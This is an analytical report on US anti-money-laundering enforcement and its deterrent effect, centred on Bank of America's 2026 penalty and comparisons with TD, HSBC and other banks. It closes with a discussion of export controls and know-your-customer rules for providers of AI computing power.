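Bank of America is the second-largest US bank, with about $2.7 trillion in assets. It admitted that it had wilfully failed to maintain an adequate AML programme, check the correspondent accounts it held for foreign banks and file SARs. FinCEN's order covers January 2018 to July 2025, which includes parts of both Trump presidencies and all of Biden's.

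Bank of America's monitoring software failed to screen trillions of dollars in transactions properly. The OCC found that the bank also knew for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to its investigators, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The BSA compliance officer and staff lacked the necessary expertise, and internal auditors missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. The bank also sent wires with inaccurate information about the payer.

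As a result, the bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. Over $1 billion of that involved what the Treasury considers priority risks, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026). These risks included fraud, suspicious trade payments connected with the Mexican border, and Chinese money-laundering networks, which typically buy drug cartels' dollars and sell them to people in China who want to move more money abroad than Chinese law allows. As at HSBC and TD, most of the poorly screened money was presumably legitimate, and even the $5 billion was not necessarily all criminal.

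Akiva reported that the Treasury also found the bank had relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other financial firms to spot suspicious customers. When a bank identifies launderers through police inquiries, it gives the police little new information. Officials said the bank had limited its compliance resources while prioritising revenue (Brown, 2026, *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*).

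The sanctions settlement concerned 475 apparent violations, which OFAC considered non-egregious. Some happened because the bank was slow to add newly sanctioned people to its watchlists, and others because badly calibrated alerts let people on OFAC's list withdraw money. OFAC described technical and human errors, whereas HSBC's employees had deliberately deleted the names of sanctioned banks.

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the OCC had ordered Bank of America to repair its programme. The order cited late SARs and the bank's failure to correct an earlier problem with customer due diligence. GRIP, a compliance news service, noted at the time that the order included neither a fine nor an asset cap. *Bank of America's new disclosure highlights compliance risk* (Kline, 2026) reports that the bank warned investors in August 2026 that penalties might follow.

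According to the OCC, the bank completed few of the major repairs after signing. More than a year later, it was still not passing on suspicious activity properly, and a gap in its monitoring had let through payments that may have been used to launder money through trade. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called the bank's response "unacceptable".

The bank disputes that it did little. Finance chief Alastair Borthwick said the day after the announcement that it had completed "a lot of the work" (Azhar, Basil and Schroeder, 2026, *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*). Chief executive Brian Moynihan said 1,000 people had moved from other units to help. The OCC's account and the bank's could both be partly true, because the OCC was describing progress up to some earlier date and the bank may have moved faster once it expected a large fine.

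### A large fine with few conditions

The Justice Department announced no charges against Bank of America. FinCEN's order requires an outside firm to search past transactions for activity the bank should have reported, and an independent review of whether the programme works. These resemble parts of a monitor's job, but the order does not impose a monitor, and the bank can keep growing. TD's treatment two years earlier was much harsher:

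| | TD Bank, 2024 | Bank of America, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal case | Guilty plea | None |
| Left to pay after credits | $3,093.9 million | $1,211.6 million |
| Payment as a share of assets | 0.71% of US bank assets | 0.045% |
| Outside oversight | Monitor for three to four years | Search of past transactions and an independent review |
| Growth limit | Asset cap | None |

TD paid about 16 times as much as Bank of America relative to its assets. Its payment exceeded a year's profit at its US bank, while Bank of America's was less than 5% of the $27.1 billion it earned in 2024. Part of the difference is easy to justify, because five TD employees took bribes to help launderers and the Treasury announced no comparable finding about Bank of America. But Bank of America reported about ten times as much suspicious money late as TD did during its backlogs, and it had neglected a formal order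 that was less than two years old. It is not obvious why it should face no limit on its growth.

Bank of America's shares opened 8% lower on the morning after the announcement. The penalty explains an unknown part of the fall, because the bank published its quarterly results the same day and the whole stock market opened lower after bad inflation figures. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that investors feared much more than a $1.2 billion charge. Two class actions followed, according to Law360's *BofA Sued After $1.2B Fine For AML Compliance Gaps*.

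Other civil penalties also grew in 2026. In August FinCEN fined the brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million, largely because it had not made the changes it promised in a 2018 settlement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*. The law firm Troutman noted that the 2018 penalty was $14.5 million. FinCEN had fined another brokerage, Canaccord Genuity, $80 million in March. Together with the OCC's $350 million penalty on American Express, these cases are strong evidence that civil enforcement has continued.

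Criminal enforcement against banks looks weaker. In June EagleBank, a lender near Washington, obtained a non-prosecution agreement and paid about $9.7 million. Its then chief executive and chief credit officer had repeatedly stopped compliance staff from closing the accounts of favoured clients who were committing cheque fraud. According to Gibson Dunn, however, the conduct had ended in 2021 and other agencies had already fined the bank and the chief executive, so the mild outcome may not reflect weaker enforcement.

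### Favouritism, new priorities or a correction

Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren see Zhao's pardon as favouritism. In early 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance. It paid in a dollar-linked token issued by World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family. World Liberty can earn interest on the money backing the token. Zhao denied trading business for a pardon, the White House denied any conflict of interest, and Trump told CBS that he did not know who Zhao was. Nobody has shown that the investment led to the pardon, but a president has a conflict of interest when he pardons the founder of a company whose business earns his family money.

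The Bank of America penalty is hard to explain as favouritism, unless the administration is using enforcement against banks it dislikes. Trump has said that the bank refused his deposits after his first term, but there is no public evidence that his complaint affected the fine. The AML case grew out of an order and an investigation that began before he returned to office, and the bank admitted the violations. The day after the penalty, the OCC reported that Bank of America and several other banks had unfairly denied services to some customers on political, religious or other grounds, though it did not fine them for this.

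A second interpretation is that the government has shifted its attention to cartels and hostile states. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* makes this argument about Bank of America, which appears to be the first bank FinCEN has penalised under this administration. FinCEN requires the bank's independent reviewers to test how well it handles cartel and drug money. FinCEN had already cut off three Mexican financial firms and acted against ten Mexican casinos. These actions match the priorities that Galeotti set for prosecutors in May 2025.

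However, enforcement may have changed less than the language of national security suggests. Most of the $5 billion that Bank of America reported late fell outside the priority risks, and the main failures, weak monitoring and late reports, were ones regulators had punished for years. The pardons and the end of ownership reporting also fit poorly with a focus on national security. Binance had served Iranian users, wallets linked to al-Qaeda and a large drug market, and cartels can use American shell companies as easily as anyone else.

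The administration says it is correcting overreach, and it has a reasonable case on some points. Agencies had disagreed for years about how to classify tokens, and the SEC often set policy through lawsuits before it wrote clear rules. The ownership law would have burdened millions of legitimate small businesses. Banks also complain that regulators once pushed them to drop risky customers and now investigate them for doing so. In June 2026 prosecutors in Washington reportedly subpoenaed several large banks about customers they had dropped for political reasons.

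But overreach is a poor explanation for the pardons. BitMEX's founders and Zhao had pleaded guilty to wilful violations, which prosecutors can still charge under Blanche's memo, so pardoning them did not protect people who could not have known the rules.

*Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international AML standards, and two other bodies found the United States was falling short in fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. The Task Force had already criticised the country's weak rules on company ownership in 2016, so the problem predates this administration.

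The three explanations probably apply to different decisions. New priorities explain much of what FinCEN has done abroad, and concern about overreach explains parts of the Justice Department's memos. Zhao's pardon is the hardest decision to defend on either ground. The Bank of America penalty may owe as much to work already under way as to any new policy, since examiners built the case over several years. Trump's appointees still chose to impose a record fine.

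### When a punishment can be reversed

Even a modest chance that a penalty will later be canceled weakens deterrence. Counting only fees from American customers, breaking the law would have stopped being profitable for Binance at a 37% chance of punishment. If a similar exchange also expected a one-in-four chance that a later president would cancel the whole penalty, that threshold would rise to about 50%. This example exaggerates what happened to Binance, which received no refund.

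Restrictions that continue after a firm has paid its fine are the penalties most exposed to politics. A fine is hard to recover once it reaches the Treasury, but prosecutors can agree to end a monitorship early, a president can end probation with a pardon, and a regulator under new leadership can lift an asset cap. A firm may also try to delay its case if it expects a friendlier government after the next election.

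Reversals can also work against firms, because Blanche's and Galeotti's memos are internal policies that a future attorney general can withdraw. Prosecutors have five years to charge most federal crimes, so they could still bring a case in mid-2031 over conduct from mid-2026, more than two years after Trump's term ends. FinCEN has six years to assess a civil penalty for most BSA violations. A pardon or a dismissal with prejudice gives lasting protection, but only to the person or firm that receives it and only for the conduct it covers.

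A large bank that expects to exist for decades should therefore give limited weight to who is president now. Bank of America's violations began in Trump's first term, continued throughout Biden's and led to a penalty in Trump's second. The founder of a new exchange may reasonably plan over a shorter period, because rapid growth can make him rich within a few years and a pardon would let him keep his earnings.

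## Whether penalties changed how firms behave

After a large penalty, a bank usually spends more on compliance. It may also report more suspicious activity, break the rules less often, or handle less criminal money. These outcomes are separate, but people often cite evidence of one as evidence of another. HSBC's thousands of new compliance staff, for example, did not prevent years of faulty monitoring in Britain. Researchers know a fair amount about spending and reports, less about repeat violations, and very little about laundering itself.

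### When a fine deters

A firm that cares only about money has a reason to obey the law if the expected cost of punishment exceeds its gain from disobeying. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. A fine due in ten years also costs less than one due today, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. The condition is therefore:

p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

Here p is the chance of punishment, F is the fine, t is the number of years before the firm pays, r is the annual return it can earn until then, and G is today's value of what it gains.

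Suppose a bank saves $50 million a year by running a cheap AML programme, earns 8% a year on its money, and faces a $1 billion fine if caught. The last column shows how likely the fine must be to make the cheap programme unprofitable.

| Years before punishment | Savings by then, in today's value ($ million) | Fine in today's value ($ million) | Break-even chance of punishment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
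| 2 | 89 | 857 | 10% |
| 5 | 200 | 681 | 29% |
| 10 | 336 | 463 | 72% |
| 15 | 428 | 315 | none: it pays even if punishment is certain |

Delay weakens deterrence because the fine loses value over time while the bank's savings grow. With a ten-year delay and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the $1 billion fine has an expected cost of only $116 million in today's money. Authorities would have to raise it to about $2.9 billion to offset the bank's gain. If they caught the bank within two years, a much smaller fine would be enough, which is one reason the slow supervision of HSBC and Riggs mattered so much.

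HSBC's American bank spent $244 million on AML in 2011, about nine times as much as in 2009. If a proper programme would have cost that much all along, the bank saved around $870 million between 2006 and 2009. The $1.92 billion settlement was about 2.2 times that, so even ignoring the delay before the penalty, underspending made financial sense for any bank that put the chance of such a settlement below 45%. This estimate is crude because the 2011 budget included the cost of catching up, the settlement also covered sanctions offences, and the calculation leaves out profits from customers HSBC should have turned away.

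The formula also omits the cost of fixing a compliance program after the bank is caught, which for TD has been hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But it assumes that somebody at the bank does the calculation and will still be there when the fine arrives. An executive who expects to leave in five years has little reason to worry about a penalty in ten. A bigger fine also has little effect on managers who aren't thinking about fines, and nothing in the facts TD admitted suggests that anyone weighed the savings against a future fine. Those facts describe managers trying to keep to a flat budget.

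### Fines compared with a year's profit

Journalists and campaigners more often compare a fine with the firm's profit. Tom Keatinge, who directs a finance and security centre at the Royal United Services Institute, called FinCEN's $125 million penalty on UBS "a rounding error" relative to the bank's earnings, according to Starling Insights' *Are AML Fines a "Rounding Error" for Banks?* (2026).

The table uses each bank's after-tax profit in the year before its penalty. HSBC's figure comes from its 2012 results. TD's cost, in Canadian dollars, comes from Insurance Portal's *TD's wealth management and insurance earnings down 2% in 2024*. Its 2023 profit is calculated from TD Bank Group's *Group President and CEO Message*, which gives 2024 earnings of C$8.8 billion, down 17% from 2023. Bank of America's profit comes from Providence Business News' *Bank of America ends 2025 with $30.5B profit*.

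| Bank | Penalty after credits | Previous year's profit | Share of profit | Weeks of profit | Source for profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | $1.92 billion | $17.9 billion | 11% | 6 | HSBC |
| TD, 2024 | C$4.2 billion | C$10.6 billion | 40% | 21 | TD Bank Group |
| Bank of America, 2026 | $1.21 billion | $30.5 billion | 4% | 2 | Providence Business News |

None of these penalties came close to threatening the bank that paid it. TD raised its dividend in the year it pleaded guilty. Bank of America earned $6.9 billion in the quarter that included its charge, compared with $8.3 billion a year earlier, according to Reuters' *BofA misses profit estimates on capital market weakness; books US$1.2 billion charge* (2026).

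The penalties look larger, though, when compared with regional profits instead of group profits. HSBC made only $100 million before tax in North America in 2011, when it was still absorbing losses on old American consumer loans. Its settlement equaled about 19 years of profit at that rate. TD's penalty also exceeded a year's earnings at its US bank. Such a fine might alarm a manager whose bonus depends on the American business, even if the group's shareholders barely notice it.

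Whether a fine deters a violation depends on how much the bank gains from the violation and how likely it is to get caught. Comparing the fine with the bank's profit only indicates whether the bank can afford it. A fine worth two weeks' profit could deter a violation that saves two days' profit, if detection is fairly likely.

### What share prices reveal

Investors may punish a bank more severely than a regulator does. Economists measure investors' reaction with event studies, which compare how a share price moved around an announcement with how they would expect it to move given the wider market. They attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the news.

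*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, found that firms penalized in Britain lost market value averaging nine times the fine. These losses occurred only when the misconduct had hurt the firm's own customers or investors, and the share price didn't react to the announcement when the misconduct had hurt outsiders, as money laundering does. This makes sense, because depositors whose own money is safe have little reason to leave a bank that also served a drug trafficker.

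Ferwerda and Zwiers (2021) studied 713 penalties against 36 international banks between 2006 and 2019. They found that banks performed worse after fines for their own misconduct, but not after fines for failing to stop abuses by customers. They concluded that banks can even profit from weak controls against money laundering.

Some studies find that shares do better around penalties. Brož (2024) examined nearly 600 penalties on banks operating in the United States from 2000 to 2022. Their shares beat expectations on the day of the announcement and fell behind some days later. Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial penalties and bank performance*, studied 671 penalties on 68 listed banks and also found a positive link with share performance. The penalties were associated with lower profits before tax but not after it, which they explained by banks deducting some penalties from their taxable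 income. (Bank of America could not deduct its 2026 penalty.)

A bank's share price may rise on the day of a fine only because investors expected a larger one. If they expect a bank to pay $3 billion and it pays $2 billion, its shares should go up, even though the bank is $2 billion poorer than if it had obeyed the law. The share price would have fallen earlier, perhaps when the bank disclosed the investigation, so an event study of the final announcement misses the drop.

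Other studies suggest a real cost to firms. In *Impact on The Firm Value of Financial Institutions from Penalties*, Ngo and colleagues studied 308 American AML and sanctions actions between 2000 and 2018 and found that a civil penalty lowered a bank's value in the following quarter. The size of the penalty made no difference, so the announcement itself may have caused the fall. According to the University of Graz's *Project AML in Banks*, Andrea Schertler and Johanna Stauder found that laundering incidents caused significantly larger share-price falls than other kinds of misconduct after the European Union's Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015. Investors' indifference in the British data may therefore partly reflect the period studied.

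TD is the clearest case. Its shares fell 6% on the day it pleaded guilty and another 4% the next day, the largest two-day fall since March 2020, according to Bloomberg's *TD Bank Shares Drop Again as Investors Weigh Long-Term Costs* (2024). TD had about 1.75 billion shares, so the fall wiped out roughly C$15 billion of market value, more than three times the penalty. TD had set money aside for the penalty in earlier quarters and booked only C$52 million of the cost in the quarter of the plea, so investors already knew about most of it. The new information was mainly the asset cap, which suggests that investors feared the cap more than the fine.

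Bank of America's shares closed 4.8% lower the day after its penalty, having recovered part of their opening loss, according to MarketWatch's *Bank of America adds a profit miss* (2026). But the bank also released disappointing results that day.

### More spending, especially by small banks

Banks spent more on compliance after 2012. JPMorgan added 4,000 compliance employees and HSBC added 3,000, while Citibank raised its annual spending on regulation and compliance by $2 billion. These figures appear in *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026), the most detailed study of the period.

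The study compared American counties that the White House had designated as high-intensity drug trafficking areas with other counties, before and after enforcement became stricter in late 2012. Banks in the designated counties faced a higher risk of laundering, so stricter enforcement should have cost them more. If the two groups of counties had followed parallel trends until then, a gap that opened afterwards would probably be an effect of enforcement. The data covered about 85,800 bank branches a year from 2010 to 2016.

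Small banks cut back their branches and deposits in the drug-trafficking counties, and large banks expanded there. The total number of branches hardly changed relative to other counties. Large banks made 14% more loans to small firms under one federal programme, and the number of secured loans they made to households rose by 14% to 20%, depending on the type of loan. For most kinds of lending, the county totals did not change significantly, because the large banks' growth offset the small banks' decline.

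This is probably because compliance has high fixed costs. A small bank needs monitoring software and a compliance officer even if it has few customers. One industry survey cited in the paper put AML costs at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones.

This is good evidence that enforcement changed what banks did, including banks that had not been fined. It is weaker evidence about penalties in particular, because the study measures the combined effect of the HSBC settlement and other events around the same time. First Bank of Delaware lost its charter over AML failures in November 2012, FinCEN created a separate enforcement division, and banks had to start filing reports electronically.

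The banks also did not necessarily get better at catching criminals. Many told the Government Accountability Office that they had scaled back along the border with Mexico because of the fines and stricter enforcement. A bank can lower its risk of punishment by dropping whole groups of customers, most of them honest, without examining anyone more carefully. The business that small banks gave up went to large banks, and Ağca and colleagues suggest that large banks may be less exposed to sanctions because they are "too big to jail". TD and Bank of America later turned out to have left very large numbers of payments unmonitored.

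### More reports, and Takáts's warning

The number of suspicious activity reports in the United States rose from about 1.7 million in 2014 to about 4.6 million in 2023. Electronic filing, more digital payments and a rise in fraud all contributed, so it is unclear from the total how much of the increase penalties caused.

Italian data allow a better comparison. For *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), Gara, Manaresi and colleagues used confidential records from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit to compare the reports banks filed before and after on-site AML inspections, including how the authorities assessed those reports. Banks filed more after an inspection, and the extra reports were not only low-quality ones. A revised version appeared in a law and economics journal in 2024. The study covers inspections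 and the measures that followed them, so it supports closer supervision more directly than large fines. Inspectors may also choose banks that are about to change anyway, although Gara, Manaresi and colleagues tried to allow for that.

Quality matters because a larger number of reports can be less useful. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) used a mathematical model to show how this could happen. A bank sees signs that a payment may be criminal and decides whether to report it. The government has limited resources and uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. If the bank doesn't report a payment that turns out to be laundering, it pays a fine. As the fine rises, the bank starts reporting less and less suspicious payments, until investigators learn almost nothing from a report.

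In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 payments that each have a 20% chance of being criminal and 100,000 that each have a 0.5% chance. Each report costs the bank $50 to prepare, and the authorities can check only 1,000 reports.

| | Fine of $1,000 per missed case | Fine of $20,000 per missed case |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected fine for staying silent about a 20% payment | $200 | $4,000 |
| Expected fine for staying silent about a 0.5% payment | $5 | $100 |
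| Payments the bank reports | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Criminal payments among them | 200 | 700 |
| Criminal payments found in 1,000 checks | 200 | about 7 |

With the higher fine, banks report more than three times as many criminal payments, but investigators who pick reports at random find far fewer than they would with the lower fine. Takáts recommended lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report to discourage them from filing weak ones.

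The argument depends on investigators being unable to tell the reports apart. But a report contains names, amounts and a written explanation, and police can search the database for a suspect they already have in mind, so a weak report might be useful years later. The model also concerns fines for missing individual transactions, whereas most of the large American penalties were for having a poor programme, and TD's problem was that it filed too few reports.

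Still, there are signs of over-reporting. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reporting had risen in most countries they considered while the quality of information fell. The Netherlands was an exception, so AML rules do not inevitably cause over-reporting. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American lobby group that wants lighter reporting duties, banks said law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of their reports. That share is low, although it leaves out reports that officers used without contacting the bank.

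### Firms that get caught twice

If penalties worked, the same firms should not keep facing new cases. In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before.

The department's figure of 10% to 20% is the share of recent settlements that involve repeat offenders, not the share of punished companies that reoffend. If 15 of 100 recent settlements involved repeat offenders, and the department had settled with 500 companies in earlier years, only 3% of those companies would have reoffended. The figure also covers all kinds of crime, so it would include a bank punished for tax offences and later for currency trading. Large companies have more employees who might break the law and attract more investigators, so they are more likely to become repeat cases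 even if their conduct is no worse.

Standard Chartered, the British bank whose monitor found faulty software in 2014, shows how misleading settlement dates can be. In 2012 it agreed to pay American authorities about $667 million for disguising payments connected with Iran and other sanctioned countries between 2001 and 2007. About half went to New York's regulator under a settlement that summer, and most of the rest was part of federal settlements in December, when the bank also signed a deferred prosecution agreement. In April 2019 it paid about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities, again mainly over Iran. Prosecutors added a new charge and extended the agreement by two years, but the bank again avoided a conviction.

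Only part of the second case concerned conduct after the first settlement, in 2012. The criminal part concerned employees in Dubai who had helped Iranian customers make dollar payments between 2007 and 2011. The settlement could hardly have deterred them, and not all of the earlier misconduct had been uncovered when the bank settled. But OFAC's part of the case included payments as late as 2014, and British regulators found weak controls in the bank's branches in the United Arab Emirates until December of that year, so the 2012 penalty did not quickly fix the bank's problems.

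A second case against the same firm can mean that the first penalty failed, or that a monitor or regulator looked harder and found what earlier examiners had missed. The date of the conduct, the source of the discovery and the similarity of the violations help distinguish these explanations.

| Firm | First penalty | Second penalty | When the second set of failures occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered | 2012 | 2019 | Mostly before the first penalty, partly after |
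| HSBC | 2012 (US) | 2021 (UK) | 2010 to 2018 |
| MoneyGram | 2012 | 2018 | 2015 to 2016 |
| TD Bank | 2013 | 2024 | Mostly after the first penalty |
| UBS Financial Services | 2018 | 2026 | Largely a failure to make changes promised in 2018 |

TD is the strongest example against fines. It paid $37.5 million in 2013, then went years without adding any monitoring rules. The fine was tiny for a bank of TD's size, so the case is weak evidence of what a larger one would have done. MoneyGram and UBS also failed to complete improvements they had specifically promised. But all five firms are in the table because authorities caught them a second time. A fair test would include every penalised firm and similar firms that escaped punishment, and would count violations by the date they happened. No such study of AML penalties seems to exist.

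### Commonwealth Bank and Westpac

A penalty is also supposed to change how other firms behave. Australia provides a rough test of this, because the regulator AUSTRAC penalised two of the country's largest banks, two years apart, for failing to report payments.

In August 2017 AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank. The bank had installed machines that accepted cash deposits and credited them at once, but its reporting system did not recognise one of the codes the machines used. As a result, between 2012 and 2015 the bank failed to report on time more than 53,000 cash deposits of A$10,000 or more. It agreed to pay A$700 million, and a court approved the penalty in June 2018.

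In November 2019 AUSTRAC sued Westpac, which had failed to report about 19.5 million international transfers, worth more than A$11 billion, on time. The bank had also failed to properly monitor customers whose payments to the Philippines and elsewhere in South-East Asia fitted known patterns of child exploitation. Westpac paid a A$1.3 billion penalty in 2020, and its chief executive resigned over the case.

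Westpac's missing reports mostly dated from November 2013 to September 2018, so the bulk of them came before AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank and are weak evidence that the case failed to deter Westpac. In June 2018, the month of Commonwealth Bank's penalty, Westpac added automatic checks for signs of child exploitation to one of its payment services. In August it told AUSTRAC about the missing transfer reports. The timing suggests that the Commonwealth Bank case may have led Westpac to search its own systems and report what it found, though the search could already have been under way.

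Even then, Westpac's response was incomplete. Its reporting failures continued for about a year after AUSTRAC sued Commonwealth Bank, and it had not added similar checks to its other payment channels. A manager who read about Commonwealth Bank's faulty deposit machines might have checked their own bank's machines without thinking of international transfers. A penalty seems most likely to change another bank's conduct when that bank can recognise that it has the same fault.

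### Less laundering?

There is almost no evidence that penalties have reduced money laundering. A broad review of the international AML system, co-led by the criminologist Peter Reuter and described in the University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, found that banks' controls had become more sophisticated, expensive and intrusive. But it found no evidence that laundering had declined since governments set the system up in 1989.

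A lack of evidence that laundering has declined does not mean it hasn't, because nobody can measure it well. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about 2.7% of the world's economic output in 2009, with a plausible range of 2.1% to 4%. With that much uncertainty about a single year, even a fall of a quarter could go unnoticed.

Researchers have to rely on indirect signs of what anti-money-laundering measures achieve. Ağca and colleagues found that stricter enforcement had no effect on local crime, but they measured offences such as murder, robbery and theft, which could continue even if the proceeds became harder to hide. In Colombia, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) found that an anti-money-laundering policy reduced bank deposits in areas with heavy drug trafficking. Some of that money was presumably criminal, so the policy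 may have kept it out of the banks, at least for a while. But banks that had relied on those deposits lent less in other areas, and small firms that borrowed from them lost sales and invested less.

The price of laundering might be a better guide, because professional launderers should charge drug traffickers more if banks' controls made the work harder. But American officials report that Chinese networks have taken over much of the business by charging far less than the brokers they replaced. These networks make much of their money by reselling the dollars to people in China, so their low fees don't prove that controls are useless. They may also need banks less than the older brokers did, but they still deposit large amounts of cash in American accounts, often under the names of students and other apparently ordinary customers.

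## What enforcement a know-your-customer regime for computing power would need

For decades, banks have had to identify their customers, but the United States does not generally require the same of companies that rent out computing power. Its closest equivalent is an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, issued the rule to stop Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy advanced AI chips, from renting them in other countries. BIS has strong legal powers but a small staff, and its best-known case against a data centre company, Singapore's Megaspeed, has already run into trouble.

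### The remote-access rule

Export controls used to cover shipping a chip but not renting time on it. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia even if sending the same chips to China required a licence.

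The new rule, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, narrows that gap. It applies to anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries also count. An operator who bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company can also need a licence.

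"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness when somebody deliberately avoids finding out. This is close to the wilful blindness that FinCEN relies on in civil cases against banks.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824. The table gives the TPP of three generations of Nvidia chips, calculated from their published speeds.

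| Chip | Announced | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster of 759 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI developers. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take this cluster over ten years at 40% of its top speed. The threshold is also stricter than an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule formally rescinds. That exemption would have let suppliers ship one recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

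The 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without crossing it, and no provider would see the total. Binance's customers got around its withdrawal limit in much the same way. Splitting up computing power is less convenient, because large models train best on chips with fast connections to one another, but smaller jobs are easy to divide.

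The second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly and that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

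### What a general duty would add

A provider now has to learn enough about its large customers to recognise a Chinese owner. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. But unlike a bank, the provider does not have to verify every customer's identity, build a risk profile or report suspicious activity. The rule applies only when there is an export, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre inside the United States.

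Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed something broader in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would identify any customer whose use passed a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time to catch only the most advanced AI development. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than controlling chip sales. A government cannot easily take back a chip after a sale, but a provider can cut off a customer the same day. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and several colleagues argued that providers can already see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, without inspecting the customer's data.

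In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and the people who owned them, and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until April 2024 but did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identification requirement rested on an older order that Trump had signed in 2021, but the department does not appear to have finalized the rule.

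Congress has considered narrower measures. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add control over remote access to the export law itself. This would give BIS a firmer legal basis than changing its own interpretation. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both houses by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins.

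### BIS's powers and its record

BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It does not have to prove intent in most civil cases, though here whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knew. For wilful violations, the Justice Department can seek up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

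A denial order can do more damage than either. It bars a person or company from dealing in goods and technology covered by US export rules, and bars others from supplying those items to them. It would hurt a data centre that runs on American chips much as losing access to dollars hurts a bank. BIS can issue a temporary order for 180 days without a hearing and then renew it. It can also add a foreign company to the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell to that company.

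The largest export-control settlements have concerned hardware and software. None involved renting out computing power.

| Company | Conduct | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2017 | Sent telecoms equipment to Iran and North Korea | $1.19 billion, including $300 million suspended |
| ZTE, 2018 | Lied to BIS about disciplining the staff involved | $1 billion, plus $400 million in escrow |
| Seagate, 2023 | Sold Huawei hard drives worth about $1.1 billion | $300 million |
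| Cadence, 2025 | Sold chip design software to a Chinese military university | Over $140 million and a guilty plea |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Sent chipmaking equipment to China's SMIC through South Korea | About $252 million |

The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The statement includes no totals, and Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million under Biden, so the claim depends heavily on what the departments counted. They also said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

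BIS had under 600 employees in 2024, many of whom process licence applications, and Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 financial year. TD spent more than twice that in the same year repairing AML controls at its American banks.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and ran data centres in South-East Asia. Reports of its purchases range from $4.8 billion to $12 billion. Investigators suspect that some of the chips went to China, which would have been illegal even before the November rule. The case is therefore a test of how BIS investigates a data centre company, not of the rule itself.

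The public record mixes official statements with anonymous accounts and untested charges:

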